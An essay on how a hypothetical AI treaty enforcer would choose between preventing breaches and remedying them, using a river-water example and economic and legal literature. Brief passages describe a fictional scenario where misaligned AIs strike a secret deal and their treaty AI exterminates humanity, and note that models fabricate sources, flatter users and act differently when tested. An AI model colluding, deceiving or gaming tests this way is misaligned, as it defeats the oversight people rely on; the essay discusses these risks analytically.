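# Choosing sanctions and remedies when an AI enforces international commitments

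## AI guarantors and the law of remedies

An AI guarantor is an AI system with the power to enforce agreements between states but no mandate to set policy. Nobody has built one. Writers on advanced AI and great-power politics have proposed it because states have no reliable enforcer for their promises to each other. Within a country, a court can send officers to seize a debtor's property. The International Court of Justice can rule against a state that has accepted its jurisdiction, but it has no force of its own to carry out the ruling. A powerful state that breaks a treaty mostly faces protest, retaliation and a worse reputation.

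An enforcer also has to decide what happens when a state breaks a commitment. A remedy is meant to put the injured party right, for instance by delivering what was promised or paying money instead. A sanction is a burden placed on the party in breach to deter or punish. Courts and economists have written a great deal about how to choose among such measures for ordinary contracts, and international lawyers have a scheme for states, but the proposals for AI guarantors say very little about it. This gap matters because the guarantor's appeal is that it has no agenda, and it would be making some policy if it had to rely on its own view of what is good or fair to choose a remedy.

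### Why states cannot bind themselves

Both sides lose something by fighting, so two states in a dispute should both gain by agreeing on the likely result without a war. Suppose they quarrel over a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it by force, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. Each can expect 30 from fighting, so any division that gives both more than 30 is better for both. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions and found two convincing explanations for why rational governments sometimes miss them. States may hide what they know about their own strength and resolve, because bluffing can win better terms. They may also see a good settlement but be unable to trust each other to keep it, which is called the commitment problem.

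Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without an effective sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings, which sustain many bargains, don't help here because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

Between states, the more common problem is a shift in power. In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state divide a good anew in each period. Suppose, for illustration, that the good is worth 1 per period and both states value each period at nine tenths of the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. The rising state would win a war with probability 0.3 today and 0.6 from the next period on. The winner takes the whole good from then on, and fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by 2.

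If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. If it waits, the most it can get in this period is the whole good, worth 1. After that, the rising state will leave it only what it could get by fighting then, which is 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, or 1.8 in today's terms. Waiting therefore brings at most 2.8, which is less than 5, so it fights now. In general, the declining state fights now if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of victory now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight on the next period (0.9 here).

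Yet both states would do better with a permanent division of 70 to 30 in the declining state's favour. The declining state would get 7 and the rising state 3, which is what the rising state could expect from war today before counting its own losses. The rising state would gladly promise this, but both states know that in the next period it could demand 80 per cent and get it.

In this example, each state knows the other's strength and motives, but they still go to war because there is no "third party capable of guaranteeing agreements", as Fearon puts it. His historical cases are more tentative than the model. In 1914, German leaders feared that Russian power would keep growing. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. The Winter War followed Finland's refusal in 1939 to cede some tiny islands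 that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused in large part because they did not trust him to stop there.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and quarrels over strategic territory to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. He also argued that disputes over things that seem impossible to divide are really commitment problems, because some agreement still exists that both sides prefer to fighting. He described another mechanism, in which a state may fight one war to remove a threat rather than buy weapons forever to deter it.

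An AI guarantor would be the missing third party. If the rising state expects to lose more by demanding 80 per cent than it would gain, it will keep to its 30 per cent, and its neighbour has no reason to attack first. States that trusted the guarantor could also spend less on weapons.

### Proposals for a guarantor

Fin Moorhouse describes such an enforcer in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He imagines the United States and China before an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take almost everything. In his example, the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. If both governments care about the order of magnitude of what they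 hold, this gamble is worth the same to them as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each of them 5,000.

So the gain from a deal is enormous, and so is the temptation to leave it once one side can see it will win. Moorhouse describes several ways to hold the deal together. The two powers could grow in step and punish small departures as they go. Each could give authority to AI systems built to retaliate automatically, or to damage their own state if it defects. Or the two could jointly build an impartial military strong enough to deter defection, controlled by AI systems bound to enforce the terms of the deal "and otherwise maintain ...".

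An old objection to a world police force is that control of it would become the biggest prize in politics. Moorhouse replies that the two powers would jointly design the AI systems that control the force, so the systems' motivations could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. His reply depends heavily on whether this can be done in practice. He is fairly unsure whether such a deal is possible, but more hopeful than not.

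The essay covers little about the consequences of a breach beyond deterrence. Suppose one power ends up with 6,000 units and the other with 4,000. The enforcer could take back 1,000, take more as a punishment, demand payment in some other form, or accept a good explanation. Forethought describes automated retaliation that would meet small defections with an "appropriately sized response", but the essay gives no rule for the size. It covers release from a deal in more detail. Courts already release parties on grounds such as duress or mistake, and Moorhouse suggests that the parties could name a future AI model with the power to void a deal that it judges poorly conceived. Making that judgment would take much more than establishing facts. The instruction to "maintain order" would also extend the enforcer's role beyond what the two powers have agreed, unless they define order.

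A wider version of the idea leaves the negotiating to the AI systems as well. The rival states' systems would work out a settlement and design the enforcer, and the governments would need to trust them without following every detail. The precedents are the American states, which gave up military power to a federal government, and the members of the European Union, which gave up parts of their sovereignty. An AI in control of weapons might give strong assurance that it will keep following a fixed set of rules, which no federal government can do. It would detect and punish defection. This version includes no consequence other than punishment and does not specify the form or amount. It also allows that verification will be imperfect and that the parties will tolerate small expected losses. Who should bear those losses is a question about remedies.

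*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a forecast written as a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, gives the most detailed picture of a guarantor at work. In the story, three AI systems come close to open conflict. Two of them are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals at odds with those of their builders. The three agree to split outer space 50, 25 and 25 per cent, with the last quarter going to the system that serves the United States and its allies. They then design a treaty-enforcing AI, Consensus-1, to uphold both this secret deal and a public arms-control treaty on AI.

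Much of the later story is about enforcement. Manufacturers take most of a year to produce new chips that can run only Consensus-1. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, cut the high-speed cables between the remaining processors, and hope that undeclared computing power stays below 5 per cent of the total. Tamper-resistant devices then let auditors confirm that nobody is training AI on the servers, so the limits on cables end and the data centres gradually come back online. Later, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban.

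Nearly all of this is prevention. AI Futures Project gives no rule for a state that trains a forbidden model anyway, or for an AI that takes 30 per cent of space when its share is 25. A commenter on the copy of *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* at LessWrong, a web forum, wrote that violators would face legal consequences, enforced by Consensus-1's robotic police. The police would still need a legal code specifying which consequences to apply.

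Consensus-1 first appeared in AI 2027, the scenario on which the later one is based. AI 2027 argues in a side note that anyone who can align a superintelligent AI to its developer's specification can also align one to a treaty. Two rival AIs would design a successor bound by the treaty, which would replace them both in stages. If a state defected when the replacement was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight that part of its own infrastructure as well as its adversary. Later, each country's own systems would find and expose its hidden data centres. In the story itself, the deal is a sham. Consensus-1 inherits the distorted goals of the two AIs that designed it and wipes out humanity in 2030.

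That ending is a warning about whether anyone could trust such a system, which is a separate problem from remedies and in some ways comes first. But even if the alignment works exactly as hoped, a system aligned to a treaty will have the same gaps as the treaty. If the text doesn't specify the consequences of a breach, the system has to find them elsewhere.

### The promise and the duties that follow a breach

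In a simple example, state A lies upstream of state B, and B has paid A to release a fixed amount of water every summer. The release is worth 100 to B. It costs A 60 in a normal year and 150 in a drought, when A's own farms and towns need the water. The treaty doesn't mention droughts or specify what happens if A fails to release the water. An AI guarantor has agreed powers to enforce the treaty. One summer, during a drought, A withholds the water.

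International law already separates the duty a state has broken from the duties it then owes because of the breach. The fullest statement of this is in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that works on putting international law into writing, had worked on the subject, on and off, for some forty years. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and tribunals often rely on them. Part One covers when a state has committed a wrongful act, Part Two what the state then owes, and Part Three how other states may hold it to account.

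Lawyers call the first kind of duty primary and the second kind secondary. A's duty to release the water is primary, and its content comes from the treaty, not the Articles. The secondary duties arise from the breach. The commentary to the *Draft articles* describes international responsibility as the new legal relations that a wrongful act creates. According to the textbook chapter *State responsibility*, the breach of any primary obligation triggers the secondary rules, whether or not the agreement has a remedy clause. If the parties wrote their own system of remedies into the agreement, that system generally prevails where it conflicts with the general rules. A guarantor would therefore look first to the remedies in the agreement, then to the general law as a default.

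The default runs as follows. The original duty does not lapse because a state has broken it, so A still owes the water. A must also stop a wrong that is still going on, which lawyers call cessation. Here that means opening the gates. If the circumstances call for it, A must give assurances that it will not do the same again. Then comes reparation for the harm already done, and it can take several forms:

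- Restitution restores the situation that existed before the wrong. A state that has seized a ship gives the ship back. The duty falls away where restitution is impossible, or where it would burden the wrongdoer out of all proportion to what the injured state gains by getting restitution instead of money.
- Compensation is payment for whatever damage restitution has not made good, so far as one can put a figure on it. Lost profits count if the injured state can establish them.
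- Satisfaction covers injuries that money does not capture, such as an affront to a state's dignity. It may be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology.

The whole scheme is based on the Chorzów Factory case, which arose after Poland took over a German-owned nitrate factory in Upper Silesia in breach of a convention with Germany. In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled that reparation must, so far as possible, erase all the consequences of the unlawful act and bring about the situation that would probably have existed without it. The wrongdoer should restore the thing itself, or pay its value if that is impossible, and should also pay damages for any loss that neither covers.

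This standard is demanding and fairly clear. It compares the injured party's actual position with the one it would have been in without the breach, which for B means a summer in which the water came and the crops grew. Water that arrives in November will not revive crops that died in August, so reparation for the lost season probably has to be money. A's cost of 150 does not affect the measure of B's loss, but it could matter in deciding, for example, whether an order to open the gates would be too great a burden on A, or whether the drought excuses A altogether.

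### What perfect detection leaves open

Detecting breaches would be hard enough in practice. In the rivalry over AI, for instance, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points to the difference between a data centre's capacity, which outsiders can estimate from satellite images, and the algorithms that run inside it, which they mostly cannot see. The water example grants the guarantor everything it could want in this respect. It has gauges on the river and knows within minutes that the gates are shut. It also knows what the release is worth to B and what it would cost A. It could then do any of these things:

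- It could hold the gates itself and open them on the due date, so that A never gets the chance to withhold the water. (A's own AI agents might also refuse an order to shut them.)
- It could compel A to open the gates now, which is specific performance: making a party do what it promised instead of letting it pay.
- It could let A keep the water and make it pay B what the release would have been worth.
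- It could make A return what B paid for this year's water, and leave it at that.
- It could charge A more than B has lost, so that neither A nor anyone else tries this again.
- It could stand aside while B takes a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that the law permits an injured state in order to bring the wrongdoer back into line. B might close its port to A's ships in spite of a trade agreement.
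- It could treat the drought as an excuse, a ground on which A's failure is not a wrong at all.
- It could hold off while the parties talk, and accept whatever new terms B agrees to, including A's release from the obligation.

The gauge reading is the same for every response on that list. Better sensors would make the guarantor more certain that the water did not flow, and perhaps more certain of the 100 and the 150, but they would not favour one response over another. Some of the responses also differ on whether there has been a breach. If the treaty, properly read, obliges A only in years when it has water to spare, then the shut gates are not a breach, and the guarantor has to interpret the treaty to decide that.

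Fearon's argument for a guarantor also leaves the choice of remedy open. In the example of the rising state, defection raised that state's share from 30 per cent to 80. To make the rising state's promise credible, the guarantor must make that state expect to lose more than the 50 percentage points it would gain. The guarantor could return the extra share to the declining state, fine the rising state and keep the money, or destroy weapons of equal value. These remedies would deter equally well if the rising state minded them equally, but only the first would leave the declining state with its 70 per cent. The argument therefore sets a minimum for the loss the defector must expect, but it sets no maximum and does not determine who should receive what the defector gives up.

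The Commission's default rules narrow the choice of remedies much further. They favour opening the gates first and fully compensating B for the season already lost. Returning B's money would not be enough if B has lost more than it paid. But an AI applying these rules would have to interpret phrases such as "out of all proportion", which require weighing one state's burden against another's benefit. It would also be applying rules that A and B may never have considered when they signed.

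## Preventing breach or remedying it afterwards

In the water example, a guarantor that controls the gates itself prevents breach in the strict sense, because A cannot breach when performance is due, however much it would gain. Deterrence leaves A in control of the gates but penalizes A for shutting them, so it works only if A expects to lose more than it would gain. If A shuts the gates and the guarantor forces them open again, the guarantor is compelling performance, but B has already gone without water for a while.

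Legal scholars draw a similar line for crime. Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, uses the term "impossibility structure" for government action that aims to make some kind of crime effectively impossible. His main example is a system for cars, then under development in the United States, that would detect alcohol and stop drunk people from driving. An impossibility structure removes people's ability to do something that ordinary criminal law would only forbid. Rich counts a steering lock as only a deterrent, because it makes theft harder but leaves the thief to decide whether to try. Roger Brownsword calls the wider practice of designing options away "technological management".

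In practice the line is less sharp. Cheng (2006), in *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, gives the example of a steel mailbox, which makes casual theft of letters nearly impossible but won't stop a thief with a lockpick or a blowtorch. He distinguishes measures that make offenders easier to catch from measures that block the offence, but accepts that these may be two ends of a continuum. A state has far better tools than a mail thief. State A could send soldiers to retake the gates, so the guarantor would also have to prevent or deter attacks on its own equipment, and would still need remedies for when prevention fails.

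Whether a measure counts as prevention also depends on which act is the breach. If a treaty bans both building and using a missile, destroying one that a state has built remedies the first breach and prevents the second.

### Agents that refuse to breach

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose a way to prevent breaches when AI agents do much of a government's work. The agents would follow their officials' instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. The proposal adapts an earlier one for agents that obey domestic law. It doesn't need a separate enforcer, since each state's own agents would refuse to breach the treaty. An AI guarantor could still require such agents wherever a breach would be carried out through software, as in the controls of A's gates.

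The proposal responds to a problem that AI agents would create. An agent that is loyal to its government but indifferent to law might break a treaty whenever that helped the government, even without an order. Other states couldn't easily tell whether an official had ordered the breach, and might assume one had. A government that intended to comply would then struggle to prove it. If other states could verify that its agents would refuse to breach a treaty, they would need fewer intrusive inspections to trust it.

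Maas and Olasunkanmi describe one way to build the check, using the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer or act. Suppose an official tells the agent to shut A's gates on 1 July. The agent would work through these steps:

1. It looks for treaty problems in the goal and in the steps it would take to reach the goal. Shutting the gates in summer is an obvious one.
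2. It finds the clause that it might breach and works out the plausible readings. The clause might require a fixed total over the summer, or a steady flow every day.
3. If the text doesn't settle the matter, it consults other rules of international law, or the rulings of an arbitral body attached to the treaty, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the act is to be a breach and compares this with a level of "acceptable legal risk". The treaty might define that level, or leave it to the arbitral body or another text.
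5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest another course. Otherwise it can go ahead.

A full legal analysis before every act might need too much computing power. The agent could use rules of thumb to decide when to look closely, reuse the stored reasoning of agents that faced similar cases, or ask a specialised agent for legal advice.

Refusal works well against forbidden acts but poorly against neglect. An agent that refuses to shut A's gates keeps the water flowing if the gates stay open by default. If they stay shut by default, A can breach by giving no instruction. To enforce a duty to act, the agent would need a standing instruction to open the gates and the power to refuse any order cancelling it. A could also get around the agent by sending an engineer to shut the gates by hand, or by using an agent that the treaty doesn't cover. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out a similar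 loophole, in which a state routes forbidden acts through the agents of a different government department.

Osmond and Jego (2026), two postgraduate researchers, argue in their preprint *Mind the Gap* that the chain-of-thought check is "merely advanced prompt engineering" and not a structural constraint. A language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, and the proposal depends on the model producing a refusal instead of a command. They think real limits belong in ordinary software outside the model, such as permissions that determine which functions an agent may use and a sandbox that confines the agent to a closed environment.

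An unlikely breach is still possible. If an agent refuses a forbidden order 999 times out of 1,000, and each attempt is independent, a government that tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. But a model's actual failure rate has to be tested, and can't be inferred from the fact that it predicts text. Software permissions can reject every command to shut a dam's gates between June and August, but they can't determine whether a country is taking a fair share of the river under a treaty in a dry year. A sensible design would probably use fixed permissions for clear prohibitions and legal reasoning for the rest, though the unclear cases are also where an agent is most likely to make mistakes.

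*Treaty-Following AI* concedes much of this. It doesn't claim that chain of thought is the best or most robust method, and it notes that current models sometimes invent legal sources, favour answers that users want to hear, and behave differently when they recognise a test. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary international law but relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profits. A written justification may therefore not show how the agent reached its decision, which makes a refusal harder to review. AI-written pleadings did better in the 2025 Jessup moot court, a leading student competition in international law, earning average to superior scores, although the judges found their substantive analysis weak.

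The same technical problem arises in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which examines how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method, "tying hands", would leave the United States worse off if it later broke the promise. A "foreclosure guarantee" would make breaking it impossible, and would fully reassure rivals who were confident it was in place. But no one yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can often cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. Rivals would also need to confirm that the known systems would refuse and that no secret ones exist.

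The guarantee would also have to carry over whenever an AI system helped build its successor. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build any successor without the same guarantee. They warn that this would probably make the systems' goals hard to change, and many researchers think people must be able to change them to reduce the risk of accidents. Such refusals could also lock in a badly chosen principle. For now, then, a guarantor that relied on refusal alone could promise only that a breach was unlikely.

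### When early intervention is worth it

*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) offers a way to decide when an enforcer should intervene, following an argument Shavell first set out in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993). The enforcer can intervene before the harmful act, after the act whether or not it causes harm, or only after harm has occurred. A town can fence its reservoir to keep polluters out, fine a hotel that has no sprinklers even if there is never a fire, or make a careless driver pay for an injury. If the technical problems were solved, the guarantor could likewise hold A's gates, penalise A on the day it shuts them, or wait and make A pay for B's dead crops.

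The choice between prevention and remedy depends partly on how well sanctions deter. In Shavell's example, an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm of 100 exceeds the benefit, so the act is undesirable. If the person pays only when harm occurs, the threat deters them only if they have at least 500 to lose, since 10 per cent of 500 is 50. If they must pay 100 for the act itself, the threat deters anyone with at least 50. Penalising the act can therefore deter people who could not pay for the harm. This is a good reason for a weapons treaty to penalise building or testing a weapon as well as using it, and an early penalty will sometimes make prevention unnecessary.

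Some breaches make even an early penalty impossible to collect. A state might use a forbidden AI system to become so powerful that nobody could make it pay, however rich it was. Patell and Guest describe a similar difficulty with tying hands: consequences that look severe today may be trivial compared with what a state could gain from overwhelming AI power. Fearon's rising state poses the same problem. In such cases an order to compensate the victim would be worthless, and threatening one would not deter the breach. The guarantor has to stop the breach, or an earlier step towards it, while it still can.

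Limited information is often a reason for an enforcer to wait. The less it knows about an act compared with the person doing it, the stronger Shavell's case for acting later, because harm is evidence that the act was dangerous. Regulators can confidently require sprinklers in a hotel, but they rarely regulate how much wood it keeps in the basement, because they can't easily judge when the amount is dangerous. Before blocking an act, even a guarantor with perfect detection must judge what the act would do and whether it would be lawful.

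Cost also affects the choice between preventing a breach and remedying it afterwards. Fencing a reservoir is cheaper than patrolling it, but Shavell calls it absurdly expensive to put a police officer in every car to stop bad driving. Using treaty-following agents would be fairly close to having an officer in every car, and cheap AI might make that affordable. The cost of constant supervision may therefore be a weaker objection to prevention than it was when Shavell wrote.

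Shavell also explains why contract law normally waits for a breach. Courts can't tell in advance who will break a promise, and the prospect of paying damages usually gives the parties enough reason to perform. Damages also leave an escape hatch for someone whose promise turns out to be very expensive to keep. An AI that controls the gates would largely solve the first problem, since it needs only to respond when someone orders them shut. It would also close the escape hatch. In a drought, A would have to bear a cost of 150 to give B a benefit of 100, when both might prefer a payment. (That choice raises the question of efficient breach, meaning a breach that saves the promisor more than it costs the promisee.)

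Cheng's main argument for blocking offences is that ordinary law enforcement can't cope with large numbers of offenders. Police can't watch every driver, and harsher penalties do little when people don't expect to be caught. US taxpayers report wages, from which employers withhold tax, much more reliably than income that no third party reports or withholds tax from. Cheng's argument hardly applies to a guarantor that detects every breach and has fewer than 200 states to watch. The case for preventing breaches by states therefore has to rest mainly on irreparable harm and on states that can't or won't pay.

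### The cost of blocking the wrong act

A guarantor that prevents breaches will sometimes block a lawful act. Suppose it blocks 100 acts, of which 95 would have been breaches, each doing 100 units of harm, and 5 were lawful, each worth 400 units to the states that wanted to carry them out. Although the guarantor is right 95 per cent of the time, its 5 mistakes deprive those states of 2,000 units of value.

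The alternative is to allow all 100 acts and remedy the breaches later. The table shows the losses that would remain with victims and with states that acted lawfully. It leaves out what the breaching states gain or pay, and it assumes that the prospect of a remedy deters nobody.

| | Block all 100 acts | Allow them and remedy the breaches |
|---|---|---|
| All harm can be repaired | 2,000 | 0 |
| Half the harm can be repaired | 2,000 | 4,750 |
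| No harm can be repaired | 2,000 | 9,500 |

If the guarantor can repair all the harm, blocking leaves the victims no better off than repair would, and it leaves innocent states 2,000 worse off. If it can repair none, blocking is better by 7,500. The two methods are equal when about 79 per cent of the harm is repairable. Even if all the harm is repairable, blocking is better when settling each of the 95 cases costs more than about 21.

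Deterrence can tip the comparison back towards remedying breaches afterwards. Suppose none of the harm is repairable, but the threat of a penalty deters states from attempting 75 of the 95 breaches. The remaining 20 do harm of 2,000, equal to the cost of blocking. A guarantor that always detects breaches and always collects penalties might well deter that many. Partial deterrence and partial repair also work together. If the threat stops half the breaches and the guarantor repairs 60 per cent of the harm from the rest, the victims are left with a loss of 1,900.

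The same arithmetic can define "acceptable legal risk". If an act is a breach with probability p, and the harm is beyond repair, blocking it prevents harm of 100p on average and loses lawful activity worth 400(1 − p), so blocking is worthwhile only if p is above 80 per cent. An agent should therefore allow an act that is 75 per cent likely to be a breach, which few treaty negotiators would expect. If the breach would do harm of 10,000, the threshold falls to about 4 per cent. These figures count only the harm to the victim and the value of lawful acts, and a treaty might reasonably weigh other things, such as respect for its terms. If the treaty doesn't set the threshold, the guarantor must decide for itself how much lawful activity to give up for a given amount of safety.

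Some losses from a mistaken block can't be repaired either. Money can make up most of the loss if the guarantor wrongly stops a shipment of grain, but not if it wrongly stops a state from shooting down an incoming missile. In the example, a lawful act worth more than 1,900 on average would make blocking the worse choice even if the breaches did irreparable harm. So the guarantor needs to know both whether the victim of a breach could recover and whether a state could recover from being wrongly stopped.

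### Justified breaches, appeals and bad rules

Sometimes a breach is the right thing to do. Rich lists the loss of beneficial crimes among the drawbacks of making crime impossible, and international law also excuses some breaches, for example in cases of necessity. A might need to shut the gates for an hour because rescuers are searching the riverbed below. An agent that interprets the treaty might allow this, but a simple lock would not. This is a serious problem for the design that Osmond and Jego prefer, because a lock that no argument can open will stay locked even when A has a good reason to breach. The parties could add an emergency override, but that would give A a way to breach the treaty.

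Prevention also changes when a state gets to argue its case. A state that thinks a treaty permits an act can ordinarily go ahead and defend its reading later, when the facts are known. Under prevention, the enforcer's reading takes effect first. A quick appeal would help, although even a few days' delay may make an act useless. Domestic courts sometimes issue injunctions that forbid acts in advance, but Shavell points out that these are often against continuing conduct, such as noise or bad smells, which has already given the judge plenty of evidence. An enforcer that blocks a state's first attempt lacks that evidence. It could make the block provisional and have the parties fund compensation for any state that later wins its case, provided that money could make up for the loss.

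Breaches also reveal bad rules. If A withholds water in every dry year, both states learn that the treaty needs a clause on droughts. Cheng considers the worry that people may not notice a rule built into their surroundings, and so won't organise against it. He proposes making such rules more transparent and involving the public in designing them. American drivers did notice one such rule in the 1970s, when regulators briefly required new cars to have a device that stopped anyone driving without a seat belt. Rich recounts that the outcry, which included complaints about "Big Brotherism", led Congress to forbid regulators from requiring the device.

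A treaty-following agent could produce similar information without any crops dying, by recording each order it refused. The records would show how often droughts made the treaty hard to keep. But A might not want B to read its officials' orders, and part of the appeal of treaty-following agents was that they would spare states intrusive monitoring. An annual count of refusals, without details, might be an acceptable compromise.

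Another objection is that people should be free to break the law and take the consequences. Cheng treats this as the most fundamental complaint about liberty. He concedes that using structural laws more would give less weight to individual rights and more to the community's welfare, but adds that selective policing also makes people less free. The objection seems weaker for treaties, because A can refuse to sign one that would lock its gates, while no driver could refuse the seat-belt device on a new car. But A's next government would inherit the lock without having agreed to it, and couldn't escape it even by paying.

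Prevention could also weaken trust. Cheng suggests that drivers who can't speed on some roads may speed more on others because they no longer feel responsible for restraining themselves, though he notes that there has been little research on such effects. Nobody knows whether states would respond this way. But if A never has the chance to shut the gates, B can't learn whether A would have kept its word, which would be useful to know in dealings that the guarantor doesn't cover.

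### Which obligations suit prevention

Prevention works best when a breach would do irreparable harm, a simple test can identify it in advance, and few lawful acts resemble it. It also helps if every breach must pass through a place that the guarantor can control. Shavell mentions a tollgate that keeps vehicles with hazardous cargo out of a tunnel. A ban on putting nuclear weapons into orbit could be enforced in a similar way, because there are few launch sites, inspectors can check each rocket's payload, and hardly any lawful payload looks like a warhead. If the guarantor delays a satellite by mistake, the parties can compensate its owner.

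A broader weapons ban is much harder to build into technology. Patell and Guest point out that AI systems that refuse to design weapons could still contribute to research later used for weapons. To prevent that, the guarantor would have to block a great deal of useful science, and its mistakes could easily do more harm than the breaches it stopped would have done. It would do better to let the research continue and block the few steps specific to a weapon.

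Breaches of trade commitments mostly call for later remedies. A tariff above the agreed rate causes financial losses that build up over months, and the state that imposed it can repay them. Trade agreements also allow exceptions, for instance to protect health, and deciding whether one applies often takes evidence and argument. A guarantor that blocked every suspicious tariff would have to decide these disputes before the tariff took effect, for little benefit.

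Water falls in between. If B's crops can survive a few dry days, a guarantor that notices the shut gates within minutes has time to hear A's explanation and still order the water released before much harm occurs. Rapid detection then provides most of the benefit of prevention. That is no longer true if a city in B depends on the river for drinking water. A and B could divide the obligation, using a lock to guarantee enough water for the city and later remedies to address any shortfall on the farms.

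Breaking a promise to share the benefits of AI causes only a loss of money, as with the trade duties, but a remedy after the breach may come too late. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe how states that lag in AI fear that a leading state will stop sharing once it is far enough ahead. By then, the leading state may be strong enough to ignore any order to pay. An automatic transfer, like those in self-executing contracts on a blockchain, would suit this promise better, provided the leading state could never take control of the payment system.

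## Compelled performance or compensation

Suppose A has shut the gates in a drought and the treaty names no remedy. The guarantor can open the gates, so that B gets its water and A bears a cost of 150. Or it can leave them shut and make A pay B 100, which is what the water was worth to B. Both aim to put B where it would have been if A had kept its promise. The legal scholar Daniel Friedmann says of contracts in general that damages and specific performance serve the same purpose by different means.

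The main difference is who decides whether the water flows. If the guarantor compels performance, A needs B's permission to keep the water, but if the guarantor only demands compensation, A can keep the water whenever it is willing to pay.

### Property rules and liability rules

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, separated two decisions that every legal system has to make. It must decide who is entitled to something, such as silence or a piece of land. It must also decide how to protect that entitlement, and they describe three ways of doing so:

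- Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts.
- Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy the entitlement by paying a price that a third party sets. The holder can't object that they would have asked for more.
- Under an inalienability rule, the holder can't sell the entitlement even to a willing buyer.

One object can fall under all three rules. A property rule protects a house against a private buyer, a liability rule applies if the government takes the land for a road, and an inalienability rule applies while the owner is too drunk to make a valid sale. In the water example, compelled performance protects B's treaty entitlement to the water with a property rule, and compensation protects it with a liability rule.

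The usual argument for a liability rule is that bargaining can fail even when everyone could gain. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract of land with 1,000 owners, each of whom values their plot at $8,000. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay $100 each to turn it into a park. The land is worth $8 million to the owners and $10 million to the town. But each owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, and if enough of them do, the total price passes $10 million and the town gets no park. A liability rule avoids this problem by letting officials set a price and force the sale.

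Treaties with many beneficiaries have the same weakness. If ten states downstream of A each valued the water at 10, A could in principle pay them all and still gain 50. If each asked for 16, the total would be 160 and A would refuse.

Liability rules also have problems. An owner may ask $12,000 for a plot when the neighbours sold identical ones for $10,000, and officials can't easily tell whether the owner is bluffing or is attached to the place. They usually pay the market price and accept that it may be wrong. Whoever sets the price can also use it for other purposes. Calabresi and Melamed observe that compensation for accidents and for land taken by the government has varied with society's views about who should be richer. This is a strong argument for having a guarantor without a policy mandate set as few prices as possible.

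### The debate over specific performance

Courts in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, normally award damages for a broken contract. They order specific performance mainly when the contract is for something unique, such as land or a painting. Civil-law countries, such as France and Germany, are more willing to treat performance as the normal remedy.

Anthony Kronman defended the common-law practice in 1978. A court can work out a buyer's loss from the price of close substitutes, but something unique has none, so an award of damages may be little better than a guess. Alan Schwartz argued a year later that every buyer should be able to choose specific performance. A buyer whom damages would fully compensate has good reason to take the money rather than depend on a reluctant seller, so damages would probably undercompensate a buyer who still asks for performance.

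Ulen (1984), in *The Efficiency of Specific Performance*, went further and argued that courts should make specific performance the routine remedy. He sees an order to perform as an instruction to bargain. In one of his examples, a tenant rents a building for $500 a month and agrees to use it only as a saloon and never sublet it. With three years left on the lease, the government bans the sale of alcohol. If a court holds the tenant to the lease, the tenant can offer the landlord, say, $550 a month to lift the restrictions, because the building would rent for $600 without them. If the landlord accepts, the building can be put to a new use without a judge having to work out what it is worth.

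Ulen's argument depends on the claim that two parties who already have a contract can bargain more cheaply than a court can settle their dispute. This was plausible for human courts in 1984. A guarantor that could value losses quickly and accurately would weaken the claim, because it would also make compensation cheaper to determine.

In *Specific Performance versus Damages for Breach of Contract*, Shavell (2005) asked which remedy the parties themselves would want. He concluded that they would tend to prefer damages in contracts to produce goods, because production might turn out to be very expensive. In contracts to hand over existing property, they would often prefer specific performance, because there is no production cost.

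The water in the treaty already sits behind A's dam, as in a transfer of existing property, but a drought raises the cost of A's promise just as a jump in the price of steel raises the cost of building a ship. Suppose one year in ten is a drought. If A must always release the water, its average cost is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 150 = 69 a year. If it can pay 100 in droughts instead, its average cost is 64. B receives water or money worth 100 either way. A could therefore charge B up to 5 less for a treaty that lets it pay, and both could be better off. A promise to return an occupied island is much closer to a sale of land, so the parties would be more likely to want performance.

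The guarantor can also choose a remedy by asking whether the parties traded the water itself or only its value. If B bought the water, the guarantor should open the gates. If B bought protection against a loss of 100, A can pay compensation instead. The choice then depends on what the parties agreed, which is the sort of question a guarantor is supposed to answer. But a treaty that names no remedy may contain little evidence either way.

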